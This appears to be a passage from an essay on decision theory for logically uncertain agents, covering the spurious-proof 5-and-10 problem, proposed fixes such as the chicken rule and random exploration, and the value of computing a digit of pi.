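2. The agent's search finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, so it takes the $5.
3. Its surroundings pay out $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. A conditional with a false first part is true in classical logic, so the second half of $P$ is true too.
5. PA can carry out lines 1 to 4 itself, so it proves $\Box P \to P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.
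7. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.

Every step in this argument is valid, and $P$ is true. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, just as "if 2 + 2 = 5, London is in France" is true only because 2 + 2 is not 5. The agent's decision rule is at fault because it treats such a conditional as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10.

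Line 2 assumes that the search is long enough, but limiting the search doesn't remove the problem by itself, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for any proof about both options, shortest first, would take the $10, since it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But in more complicated surroundings, the misleading proof may be shorter. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks proofs supplied from outside. A malicious supplier gives it a valid but misleading proof, and the agent acts on it. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

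An agent that is uncertain about its own hardware is never quite sure what it will do, so it avoids dividing by zero. But suppose it nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be disastrous, because it would be malfunctioning in every case where it goes right. If this is its only reason for going left, it has made the same kind of mistake as before.

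Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will not take an option immediately takes it. If its proofs are sound, it can never prove in advance that it will refuse the $10, which blocks the usual proof of the misleading conditional. The rule is dangerous if the proofs are unsound, because one faulty proof that the agent won't jump off a cliff would make it jump.

**Random tests.** The agent can take each option with some small probability and learn from the results. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's agents also rely on repeated testing. An agent that takes the $5 on one day in a hundred gives up an average of five cents a day. That loss is small, but testing an option like driving off a cliff could destroy the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why a logical inductor needs such tests. A trader can bet that a good option will turn out badly. If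 the agent then avoids the option, the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet the next day.

Even a harmless test can mislead an agent about the results of a settled policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her character or her source code. If she steals only as a rare random test, she may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted the theft, but she would not get the job if stealing were her settled policy.

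People seem to hold their surroundings fixed, ignore facts about themselves, and ask what the surroundings would do if they chose differently. This is Berto and colleagues' answer to the sum, applied to a decision. The reasoner keeps the code that pays out the money and gives up the fact that the agent takes the $5. This works here because the code that pays is separate from the code that chooses. When the surroundings contain a copy of the agent, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, the reasoner must also decide whether the copy's choice changes, and there is no agreed answer.

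Holding the surroundings fixed seems the most promising of these repairs, because it addresses the misleading conditional directly. But it amounts to a theory of counterpossibles for decisions, and nobody has a general one. Giving up logical omniscience isn't enough, since a bounded agent may also work out what it will do before it acts.

### What it is worth to know a digit

Savage's bettor can't use the standard theory to decide whether computing a digit of pi is worth the effort. The theory assumes an agent who is already certain of the digit, so it assigns no value to any computation, however easy.

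The value of a computation to a bounded agent, such as the logic student with her truth table, is how much she expects it to improve her choice. Suppose a ticket pays $20 if a certain digit is a 7, and computing the digit costs $5 in computer time. Her credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1. Without computing, she should buy the ticket if it costs less than $2. If she computes first, she buys it only if the digit is a 7.

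| Price of the ticket | Expected gain without computing | Expected gain after computing, before paying for it | Value of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.00 | $1.90 | $0.90 |
| $2 | $0 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| $4 | $0 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| $10 | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Knowing the digit is worth at most 9% of the prize, a maximum reached when the ticket is fairly priced by her present credences. She should consider spending $5 to learn it only if the prize is more than about $55.

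She can go wrong by valuing a long computation one step at a time. Suppose the computation has 100 stages at a cent each, and the ticket costs $2. The whole computation costs $1 and is worth $1.80, so she should do it. But after 99 stages she may still have no idea whether the digit is a 7. If she compares the cost of each stage with the value of what she learns from that stage alone, she will never start. The logic student was in a better position, because each row changed her credence.

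The money she has already spent doesn't matter either. If she has spent 99 cents and discovers that finishing will cost another $1.50, she should finish, because the answer is still worth $1.80, even though she would not have started if she had known the total would be $2.49.

### Deciding how long to decide

In practice she may not know how long the computation will take. Estimating that takes time too, and so does working out whether the estimate is worth making. If she insisted on settling each of these questions by calculation before moving on, she would never place a bet. This regress is a good candidate for the paradox Savage asked about.

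It does show that nobody can calculate the best amount of calculation from scratch. At some point an agent has to follow a rule that she has not first shown to be worth following, though the rule can still be a good one.

Suppose that knowing the digit is worth $1.80 to her and she has no idea how long the computation will take. She can compute until she has spent $1.80 and then give up. If the computation finishes before then, she has spent only what it cost. If it doesn't, she has spent $1.80 and missed a gain worth $1.80, for a total loss of $3.60. Someone who knew the cost in advance would never have started, and would have lost only the $1.80 gain. So the rule never costs her more than twice what perfect foresight would, and she can use it without estimating how long the computation will take.

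The rule works poorly for the $10^{100}$th digit, because she already knows that no budget of hers will be enough. It also assumes the $1.80 she calculated from her credence of one in ten. She could look for a better rule that uses more of what she knows, but she doesn't have to find the best rule before using a reasonable one.

There may be reasons other than cost to leave a digit alone. Suppose that a reliable predictor looks up a remote digit of pi. If it is odd, he asks the agent for $10. If it is even, he gives the agent $100, but only if he predicts that it would have paid the $10 had the digit been odd. To an agent that gives each case a probability of one half, being disposed to pay is worth

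$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$$

dollars. If the agent first computes that the digit is odd, paying looks like throwing away $10, since the case in which it would have received $100 is now known to be impossible.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* observes that a weak agent designing a stronger one would want the stronger one to pay. The post therefore suggests that an agent should sometimes decline to calculate, and act on probabilities inherited from creators who could not do the calculation. It should still compute the digit for an ordinary bet when that is worth the effort. To follow this advice, an agent would have to recognise which kind of offer it had received before calculating.
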